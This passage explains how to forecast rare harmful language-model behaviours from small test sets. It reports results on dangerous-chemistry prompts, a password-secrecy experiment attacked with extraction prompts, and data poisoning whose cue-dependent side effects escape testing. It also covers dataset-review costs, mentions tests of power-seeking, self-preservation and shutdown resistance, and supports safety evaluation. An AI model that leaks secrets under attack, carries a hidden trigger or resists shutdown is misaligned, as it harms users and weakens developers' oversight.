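Here $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts that score above $\psi$. If the line holds, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts divides $-\ln p$ for the worst prompt by a constant factor. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has a probability of $10^{-8}$ and the worst of 1,000 has $10^{-4}$. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase, so the forecast is $10^{-2}$ for 10,000 prompts and $10^{-1}$ for 100,000. A failure that testers would almost certainly never see could then occur in one of every ten answers to the worst prompt.

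Jones and colleagues used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, mostly requests about dangerous chemicals and germs. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that assumed a bell curve. Across all settings, the typical error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. Anthropic's short account of the work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, also describes multiple-choice tests of power-seeking and self-preservation. The forecast probabilities in those tests were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for simpler methods.

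*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) explains why the forecasts can err in either direction. The method treats the worst of 1,000 test prompts as roughly a one-in-1,000 prompt, but on a logarithmic scale that prompt is on average rarer. The fitted line therefore tends to be too steep and the forecast too high, which is the safer error.

The forecast can be far too low if users send a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. In one experiment, a model had to keep a password secret, and 0.32% of the prompts came from an especially effective attack. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a simulated deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. For real prompts that WildChat marks as toxic, the forecast also underestimated the probability that the answer would begin with an offensive word, in all eleven models tested.

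A side effect that depends on a cue creates the same problem. If a developer tests the model trained on poisoned fish recipes only with questions about road trips, the line will reveal little about how the model answers questions about fishing trips. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until the forecast becomes accurate, which cut the squared error about 60-fold in the password experiment. But they tested only new prompts of the same kinds used in that fine-tuning, so their results don't show that the method works for a cue nobody has found.

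### The cost of a review and the cost of a miss

How many false alarms are tolerable depends on what it costs to review one. If a flagged dataset has a probability $P$ of being harmful, a review costs $c$, and a miss costs $L$, the review is worthwhile when

$$P\,L > c$$

assuming that the review would reveal the harm. Suppose a review takes two days of a specialist's time and costs $2,000. In the earlier example, where 14% of the alarms were true, reviewing them all makes sense if a miss costs more than about $14,000. A company that had to retrain and re-release a commercial model would probably spend far more than that.

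The extra test that reduced the alarms from 58 to 12 would save about $91,000 in reviews, but it would also miss 0.8 harmful datasets on average. Ignoring the cost of the test itself, the test is worth using only if a miss costs less than about $113,000. For a side effect such as too many bullet points, the saving is clearly worth it. For resistance to shutdown, the developer should probably review all 58, or use the test only to decide which to review first.

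This assumes that reviewers are equally careful however many false alarms they see, which may be too optimistic. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found high miss rates when 20% of the reference examples were positive, and a much better balance between misses and false alarms when 50% were. A developer could add datasets with known side effects to the review queue to make true alarms less rare and measure how many of them reviewers miss.
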